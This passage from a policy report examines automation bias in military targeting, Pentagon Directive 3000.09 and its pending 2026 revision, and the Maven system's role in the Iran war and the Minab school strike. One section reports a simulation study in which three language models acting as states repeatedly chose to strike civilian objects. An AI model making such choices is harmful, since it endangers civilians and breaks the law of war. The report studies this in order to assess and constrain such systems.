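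People may behave differently at work than they did in the experiment. When Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, posted the abstract on his security blog, a reader wondered whether the participants had acted differently because researchers were watching. The reader quoted the article's mention of reports that many operators of Lavender, a system Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept explain how the system was used. The experiment cannot settle this because it leaves out fatigue, pressure from superiors and the routine of an operations room, all of which could push people towards quick approval.

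The other experiment took place at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short filmed scenes from the viewpoint of a gunner protecting a patrol. In one set of scenes, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera, and the cadet could aim and shoot with a mouse. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some scenes had on-screen labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

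The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. The cadets made many more mistakes when the stranger was carrying a camera, so they needed help with the kind of fact that a correct label supplies. Yet the correct labels did not measurably improve their decisions.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw themselves, and that this may be partly because the instructions warned them at the start that the labels could be wrong. That would be useful for designers to know, because a blanket warning gives people no way to tell a good label from a bad one, so the easiest response is to ignore them all. But 81 people is a small sample, and a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

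People seem to rely on a machine more when they have little else to go on, which would partly reconcile these results with the aircraft experiments. The Australians could watch the stranger for about 20 seconds, whereas the people who took the most AI advice in the nine-country survey were those who had failed at the task during practice.

### Designs meant to improve judgement

Making people judge before they see the advice could help, because an officer who has already studied the image has something to compare the label with. The aircraft experiments cannot show whether this order helps, since participants judged first in every trial with advice. They do show that judging first is not enough, as people who had just given a correct answer still switched to a wrong one.

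The order also helps investigators if the system stores both the first judgement and the final one. They can then see how often an officer changed his mind and, once they know the truth about the target, whether the change was for the better. They could not learn this from a log of approvals. But the order takes more time, and an officer may become attached to a poor first guess.

The evidence for showing users an AI's test record is the most direct, because researchers varied the record at random. The cadets responded strongly to it. So did the best performers in the nine-country sample, who switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the AI had been tested and 16 per cent when it was still in testing. However, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with below-average trust in AI largely ignored the record.

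In these experiments, the test record was also uninformative, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. The cadets still gave its advice more weight, as most sensible people would. An accurate record should help people who take it into account, but a record that overstates an adviser's reliability would mislead them more than it would mislead people who ignore it.

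Even a true record can mislead if it comes from different conditions. Suppose a system correctly identifies 950 of 1,000 vehicles in a test, getting 891 of 900 right in open country and 59 of 100 right in towns. An officer planning a strike in a town would see "95 per cent accurate" on the screen, although the system was right only 59 per cent of the time in towns. The screen should show the record for the kind of target and place at hand, or state that nobody has tested the system there.

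People may check a system less carefully when it has a very good record, because they rarely catch an error and so have little reason to keep looking. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, similarly warns that control can get harder as AI improves.

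That makes independent verification more important. In the nine-country experiment, people switched three to four percentage points more often in the hard trials, where a hidden feature made it impossible to confirm the answer. This suggests that people lean on advice when they cannot check it, but the hard trials also allowed less time and always came last, so the hidden feature may not fully explain the difference. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti provides broader support for verification. As Kahn and colleagues summarize it, the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it themselves.

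A second check catches more errors when it can fail for different reasons than the first. Suppose software mislabels 10 vehicles in 100, and an analyst with a separate source, such as an intercepted radio call, catches nine of those errors. An analyst who has only the blurred image that misled the software may catch two or three. A 2026 bill in Congress would require second-source checks, and its drafters would have to define what counts as a second source.

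Explanations have produced mixed results. In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between human and machine sources and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the extra approvals are correct. Kahn and colleagues report research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

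An explanation of one target also leaves out the targets the software discarded. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this a triage trap: the system shows a single "best" target, and the commander can only approve or refuse it. The essay proposes that doctrine should require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or their own uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. It gives no data, but its argument is sound within that limit, because an officer cannot choose the second most likely vehicle without knowing there was one.

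People recommend training more confidently than the evidence supports. Taken at face value, the nine-country results suggest that a very short course could do harm, by teaching people who know nothing about AI just enough to trust it too much. But those results compare different people and did not follow anyone through a course. The content of training also matters, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust the system.

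*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends qualification standards for users and cites a civilian case in support. American regulators linked drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent, but the company required no training or certification, and drivers could ignore the instructions. The regulators opened a new investigation four months later. The case suggests that alerts alone may not be enough, but it cannot show that training would have worked better.

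This research offers almost no direct evidence on whether limiting workload helps. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test how people judge targets after approving many of them over a long shift. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita list workload, time pressure and stress among the factors that can make automation bias worse, but leave them outside their study. The Army War College article adds that attention may fade when the job is mainly watching displays.

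Software can produce targets much faster than people can check them. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. A cap on approvals per shift would be a reasonable precaution, but any particular number would be a guess without testing. The department could test possible caps by giving officers 20, 60 or 120 practice proposals in a shift, with known errors among them, and counting how many of the errors they catch.

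### Language models in simulated wars

The advice in these experiments was a label or a recommended strike. Armed forces are now also trying out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can generate a whole plan and arguments for it. Thunderforge, an American project, is meant to use them to draft operational plans and orders and to test alternatives in simulated battles. A plan is harder to check than a label, which an officer can compare with a picture, because it rests on dozens of assumptions, many of which may be unstated.

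*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three such models choose targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. The models played the part of states in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, and each crisis ran over several turns. Drinkall counted how often the models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and scored each strike for simulated civilian casualties.

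All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have made the models look more restrained than they were.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The nearly fourfold difference between LLaMA and Gemini supports this for his scenarios. He does not apply the rates to systems that companies have adapted for military use. They should not be applied to the models of late 2026 either, since developers have released several newer generations. The method should remain useful after these rates are outdated, because the department could run the same simulations on any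 model before buying it and again after each update.

The models in these simulations acted directly, with no officer involved, so the results show what models might propose but not how many of those proposals a person would stop. Measuring that would require an experiment like the one at West Point, with officers reviewing a model's plans, some of them unlawful, and having enough time and information to notice the unlawful ones.

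## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The experiments suggest that a person's approval can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what he can see, how long he has and what he knows about the machine. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, neither requires a person to approve each strike nor bans autonomous weapons. As deputy secretaries of defense, Ashton Carter signed the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions set a standard for human judgement, require testing, and require senior officials to approve some weapons.

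### How the directive sorts weapons

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself once activated. The category includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a person who supervises the weapon and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a class such as a tank model. An operator therefore selects the targets when ordering an attack on the five launchers parked at a quarry, but leaves the selection to the weapon when ordering an attack on any launcher in the valley.

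The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less clear for missiles that find their target after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on. It sets no minimum for that probability. For example, a crew might fire at a launcher last seen ten minutes ago, using a missile whose sensor searches a circle two kilometres across. A fuel truck may have driven into the circle since then, and the missile might hit it, but the directive would still classify the weapon as semi-autonomous.

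The directive excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions an operator guides by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system. It also excludes cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, directed the department's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023. He told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department had seen no need to add them to the directive.

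### The standard and the duty to test

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate" or "human judgment", though it defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator". Because the rule concerns design, a weapon can satisfy it even if a particular commander uses the weapon carelessly. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize or operate these weapons to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

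Other provisions are more concrete. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions it will perform and which the operator must perform. The services have to certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement.

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification and validation, which check that the hardware and software work as designed and suit their purpose. They then need developmental tests and a realistic operational test. Testers must allow for an enemy who adapts and look for unexpected behaviour. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that the department can reprogram the software quickly. After the first operational test, the department's director of operational testing oversees decisions about what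 further testing a modified system needs.

The directive does not specify how well a weapon must perform. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that it will work, and minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. As the Patriot shootdowns showed, an error rate that is acceptable when few friendly aircraft are flying can be far too high when many are. A single error rate in a test report therefore cannot show whether a weapon is acceptable unless the report also states how many friendly aircraft or civilians it assumes are present.

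### The senior review

An autonomous weapon outside the directive's exemptions needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers and testing officials supports these officials.

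| What the officials must verify | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows it | Demonstrations show that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area of attack | The weapon stays within the intended limits, or stops or asks | No separate check |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
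| Failure and interference | The design addresses both | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changed conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and showed that it can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Users have adequate training and readily understandable controls |
| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use will be consistent with them |
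| Law | Preliminary legal review is complete | Full legal review is complete |

The directive requires three senior officials to be satisfied with the training before troops receive the weapon. This check addresses the gap in the Army's rules that let poor Patriot training go uncorrected.

They can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver paragraph sets no time limit and does not define urgency. In the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review, but the 2023 version dropped that exception. The services must still conduct a legal review under a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover, but after a waiver the senior officials would no longer have to verify that it had happened.

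Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked a department official about this in January 2023, he said he could not comment on individual weapons. It may be that no weapon had needed review, that the services avoided proposing weapons that would, or that the reviews were secret. Each possibility would call for a quite different response from Congress.

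### A gun, a drone and a piece of software

Some autonomous weapon systems need no senior review, such as a gun that defends a warship against missiles. After a sailor switches the gun to automatic, it finds incoming missiles by radar and fires at them, while the sailor watches and can stop it. The directive exempts weapons from this review if an operator supervises them, they attack equipment and not people, and they defend a crewed ship or occupied base against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. The gun still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review. Department guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and a congressional committee could ask for that document.

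If the sailor could not stop the gun, the gun would need the review. If the Navy put the gun on an uncrewed ship, the gun would have needed the review under the 2012 text but not under the 2023 text, which added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

Patriot appears to fit the same exemption when it defends a base in an automatic mode. But in 2003 its crews killed friendly airmen under the conditions that justify the exemption: an apparent missile, very little time and a person supervising. Although the exemption makes sense for weapons the services already understand well, those deaths are a reason to apply the fielding check on training to exempt weapons too.

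Now suppose an operator sends an armed drone into a valley for an hour to find and destroy rocket launchers. The drone compares the vehicles it detects with its stored descriptions and attacks the best match. The operator has chosen only a type of target, so the drone selects the specific vehicle. This makes it an autonomous weapon system outside the exemptions, and the department must approve it before development and again before fielding.

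The same drone would need no senior review if it could only home in on one launcher that an analyst had picked out. It would also need none if the analyst picked a particular column of five launchers and the drone chose which to hit. It would need review if the manufacturer later added the mode that searches the valley. It would also need a new review if the department had approved it for open desert and then wanted it to search for targets in towns, provided the change was substantial enough to fall outside the original approval.

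The third system is software that ranks vehicles in surveillance video and recommends which to strike. If it is part of a weapon, such as a tank's fire-control computer, it helps make that weapon semi-autonomous, so the weapon must meet the directive's testing and design rules but does not need the senior review. If the software runs in a command post and sends recommendations to people who choose among many weapons, it is probably not a weapon system, in which case the directive does not apply. The Maven targeting system does this kind of work. A 2026 House proposal would require the department to write rules for such software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change."

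The officer who approves 120 strikes in a shift could therefore be using software that nobody had to examine under this directive. Other department policies do cover it, including a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI, such as testing and monitoring. But when the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, so it cannot show how common these gaps are, and some of the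 ten were at an early stage.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The department's own news service reported that the core of the directive was unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart and the new working group. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it had turned a vague review process into a usable procedure without major new limits. These assessments are broadly right, but several smaller changes matter.

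Some of the 2023 changes made the policy stricter. The 2012 text required attacks to stay within the time frame a commander intended, and the 2023 text added the geographic area. It also added the AI ethical principles and requirements to review a weapon again after substantial changes and to monitor whether new conditions call for more testing.

Other changes gave the department more discretion. The 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires it to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The 2012 directive also required testing of any change made after the first operational test, which the 2023 version replaced with whatever "appropriate" testing the director of operational testing orders. This change has a practical justification, since developers may update software every few weeks and a full trial each time would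 be impossible. But it makes safety depend more on whether the director has the staff and independence to insist on a test.

The department also dropped a rule about lost communications. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they could not choose new targets by themselves if jamming cut the link. A weapon designed to choose new targets in that situation would now count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review. The change replaces a ban on such designs with a review in which three officials can approve them, and the deputy secretary can waive that review.

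The 2023 definitions replace "human operator" with "operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill the role.

### Whether "appropriate" is good enough

One argument for a flexible standard is that people can exercise judgement before a weapon chooses a target. If eight missiles will reach a ship within 20 seconds, requiring someone to approve each shot would leave two and a half seconds per missile. The captain can more usefully decide whether to switch the ship's gun to automatic, given what else is flying nearby. Similarly, a commander may send a drone to attack air-defence radars in ten square kilometres of empty desert for 30 minutes, after checking that nobody else uses radars of that type there. The commander has then already chosen the area, duration and type of target, so approving the final shot might add little.

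American officials have argued in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, and that what matters is human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use one. The Vincennes and Tornado shootdowns support part of this argument, since human approval did not prevent either one.

Judging an attack in advance is risky because conditions change. An operator who sends a drone into a valley at 14:00 knows only what intelligence shows at that time. If a family drives into the valley at 14:40 in a truck that resembles a launcher, nobody has judged whether to attack that truck. The longer the drone searches and the more civilians move through the area, the more likely it is to encounter something the operator did not consider. The directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgement could account for search time and civilian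 movement, but the directive does not specify how.

The vagueness also makes the standard hard to enforce. Two officials could disagree about whether a weapon that spends an hour over a valley allows enough human judgement, and neither would be misreading the directive. A committee that suspects a breach has no specific test to apply to the weapon. Human Rights Watch welcomed the existence of a policy but called the 2023 version "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

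Congress does not control the directive's wording either, although the NDAA for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change. A future secretary could keep the phrase but approve much looser uses under it, or remove it.

The supporters are right that judgement can come early, and a law requiring approval of every shot would make some missile defences useless. But the Pentagon could keep that flexibility and still tell Congress what officials decided. For each weapon they approve, the reviewers could record the largest area, longest search and types of target they considered appropriate, and give the committees that record in classified form. The committees could then compare it with how commanders use the weapon.

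### "Meaningful human control" and the Political Declaration

The main rival standard is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Many governments and campaigners have since used it in the UN talks, but they have not agreed on a definition. Most versions require the person responsible to understand how the weapon will behave, know enough about the target and its surroundings, and limit where and for how long the weapon operates.

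Meaningful human control and the directive's standard of appropriate human judgement would often give the same answer. The ship's gun and the drone over empty desert could probably meet both. The standards differ over a drone that spends six hours choosing among trucks near a town. Meaningful human control sets a minimum for every attack, and most versions would rule out this use as unlawful or improper because the person who launched the drone could not know enough about each attack. The directive would leave the decision to three officials, who could accept quite a low level of human judgement if they thought the circumstances justified it. American officials have objected that "control" suggests steering a weapon throughout its flight, which crews cannot do with many ordinary homing missiles.

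The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, a few weeks after the new directive, and more than 50 countries later endorsed it. Unlike the directive, the declaration covers military AI in general, including software that only recommends targets. Countries that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, that legal reviews and testing should take place, and that training should reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no minimum level of human control over an attack.

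The Trump administration's position on the declaration is unclear. Its main policy document, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), replaced the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and does not mention the declaration. The omission gives other governments little reason to think the United States is still promoting the declaration, though it is not a withdrawal.

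### The pressure to rewrite the directive in 2026

On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, raised the directive with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The department wanted to increase the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, more than 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief quotes Ernst as saying that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She asked if the department had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping up.

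Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He wanted systems that could search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and he described a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in its first 90 seconds of flight. He said there would be "different risk levels" and that the policy should change more often than it had.

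He did not say whether a formal review had taken place, and his examples do not show what is wrong with the current text. The directive does not cover an unarmed vehicle that only searches for mines. An interceptor in space might not count as local defence of a ship or base. If it did not, it would need the senior review, but the department could still build it with the officials' approval or a waiver. His case for revision would be stronger if he identified a weapon that the review had delayed or wrongly stopped.

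Michael's reference to risk levels relates to a dispute about the directive's definitions. The current directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A replacement could sort them by the danger they pose, so that a drone searching an empty sea would face lighter rules than one searching a town. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update, even though people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

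Amending the directive seems better than using a risk score to decide which weapons need review. Who selects the target is a fairly clear test, while a risk score would require officials to estimate a weapon's danger before deciding whether to examine it. Amendments could fix the directive's weak points, for example by stating how likely a homing missile must be to detect only its chosen target, and by covering software that recommends targets. Risk could then determine how demanding the review is.

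The department's targeting doctrine is already moving towards more autonomy. Officials approved a revised version in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the new text envisions systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A department official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Directive 3000.09 contains no such guarantee, and the ship's gun in automatic mode works without a human in the loop. A committee given this assurance should ask which written rule contains it.

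On 5 June, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. His memorandum gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and required an annual review after that. It said the update should ensure that the department adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. The order does not mention the standard of human judgement, so the department could keep, define or drop it. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI with the military chain of command, not outside regulators.

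No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publicity, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive remains in force unless the department has replaced it, and it would also bind the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the department plans to have in initial operation by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo instructing officials to confer with Congress by the end of December about the command's powers to buy equipment. The defence committees could use those meetings to ask whether the secretary has signed a new directive and, if so, when he notified them.

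## The Maven targeting system and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System runs in command posts and recommends targets and weapons to the people who choose them, so Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover it. American forces relied on it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and officials have told Congress how much faster it made them. According to officials involved in the department's investigation, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab on the first morning of the war.

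The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, took its place. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. The Defense Department's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

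### From raw data to a commander's decision

CSIS drew on the department's public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished Palantir documents. The demonstrations are good evidence of what a user can do on the screen. The Palantir documents are a seller's description, so they show which functions the company offers but not how well they work or how often soldiers use them.

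Maven's first step is data fusion, which puts material from many sources on one map. This material can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a version of Maven that drew on 179 data sources. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said they had spent 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

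Combining data from different sources makes it easier to find but does not update it. A label that someone typed into a database ten years ago can appear on the same map as this morning's video.

Image recognition models trained on labelled examples then search the pictures for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts review the labels. If the software labels a truck as a rocket launcher, that label is based on what the truck looks like. Whether the truck is a lawful target also depends on who is using it and who is standing nearby.

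In older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the desert landscapes that dominated its training data. Developers have had time to improve it since, so those figures may not describe the system used in the 2026 war. The department and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

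Large language models work mainly on text. Palantir's documents describe tools that let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants for particular tasks. Anthropic's Claude has been the underlying model so far. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. These accounts show what the models can be used for, but not that they choose targets. A Palantir video from 2023 shows an assistant proposing battle plans, but the company was still planning those features at the time.

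The last function is weapon matching, which the department has demonstrated publicly. A user selects a detected target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike it. The user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result from the same screen.

A request goes up the chain of command between the recommendation and the order. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes Maven as a decision-support system whose workflow follows the Army's existing procedures for approving a strike. A commander therefore still decides, but relies on a map, labels and a ranking that others have prepared with the software's help.

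### What officials have said about its use in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

Much less is public about how Maven contributed. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) calls the exact use unclear, and Al-Monitor wrote only that "it can be assumed" that Maven's speed played a central role. Officials have not said how many targets came from image recognition and how many from lists that analysts had compiled over years. The source matters because image software can mistake a bus for a launcher, while an old list can contain a building that has changed hands.

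The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and on what political leaders order. Maven may have been necessary for 1,000 strikes in a day, but the total alone cannot show how much of it was due to the software.

### Twenty people, and weeks into hours

The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven for artillery in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The most repeated claim about the system, as Probasco reports it, is that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

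Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. When Probasco compares the 20-person team with the 2003 cell, she does not define "performance" or give an error rate. The 2003 cell was looking for real enemies who were trying to hide, while the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. Company engineers also worked beside the soldiers, and it is unclear whether the count of 20 includes them. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but weak evidence of how well 20 people would do in a war.

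The claim has also been exaggerated when repeated. Kahn and colleagues cite the same paper for a hundredfold reduction in "the time needed to accurately target", but the hundredfold difference in that paper is in staff, 2,000 compared with 20.

Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave the wartime figures to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 14 May 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He says they cut the time to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Elsewhere, he says targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds".

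These two claims may describe different tasks. Synchronizing could mean getting several headquarters to agree on a list, while the claim about seconds could refer to finding one vehicle in a video. Stanley does not define either task. He contrasts the campaign with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where analysts sifted drone footage by hand, but does not say how anyone measured the change. An anonymous official in Manson's book describes a tenfold gain in speed from image recognition and a further fivefold gain from language models. Together these would make a fiftyfold gain, whereas going from days to seconds would be a gain of more than a thousandfold.

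Stanley told the subcommittee eleven weeks after the Minab strike that "the question now is not whether it works." His statement contains no error rate and does not mention the school or civilian casualties.

Counting the targets struck cannot answer that question, because the count includes mistakes. The school was presumably one of the first day's 1,000 targets. Measuring the time spent per target cannot answer it either, because that time falls both when staff no longer have to copy coordinates between eight systems, which is an improvement, and when they stop checking whether a building is still a barracks.

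To measure accuracy, someone would have to investigate every strike, or a random sample, and compare what each weapon hit with the description in the target record. The department would also need to count the real targets that reviewers wrongly rejected, because a system that recommends only the ten most obvious targets could be perfectly accurate and of little use.

The best argument for Maven is that its speed can improve accuracy. If it saves an analyst hours of collecting data, the analyst can spend those hours looking for evidence that the target is wrong. But commanders can also use the time to approve more strikes. In Iran they were under orders to hit a very large number of targets at once, which left little of the saved time for checking.

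### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people at the school, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

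The department has not publicly accepted responsibility. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold back the investigators' report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have come out by early December, so most of what is known about the error comes from anonymous officials.

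The accounts agree that the target data was outdated. In March, The New York Times (2026) described a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The most detailed later account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), carries Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the full investigation. The officials said an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

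The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which listed it as a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, and the officials said Maven had condensed much of that work into several minutes.

Accounts differ on what the software contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why personnel expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

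By contrast, CNN's sources said the department's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of the sources said senior commanders chose to ignore the warnings for "expediency", in CNN's text as carried by KEYT, a local broadcaster. Neither outlet identifies that platform as Maven, so both accounts could be true. One system may have carried warnings while people waited for another to provide them.

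The difference affects the remedy. If officers went ahead because Maven showed no warning, they made what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because a machine did not alert them. Better training and a better alert could help. If commanders saw warnings and overrode them to meet a deadline, another alert would probably have made no difference.

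Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources blamed people. That is consistent with most of what came out later, since people failed to update the record and approved the strike. But it doesn't rule out that Maven contributed to the error. According to the officials, the software turned an uncorrected record into a recommendation within minutes, and some of the staff who should have checked the record assumed the software had.

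Two other allegations have little support. Nothing in these accounts suggests that image recognition mistook the school for a military building, and there is no good evidence that a chatbot picked it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a language model apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude functions. More than 120 House Democrats asked the department in March if it had used AI to identify the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role, citing the investigation.

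### Where people could have stepped in

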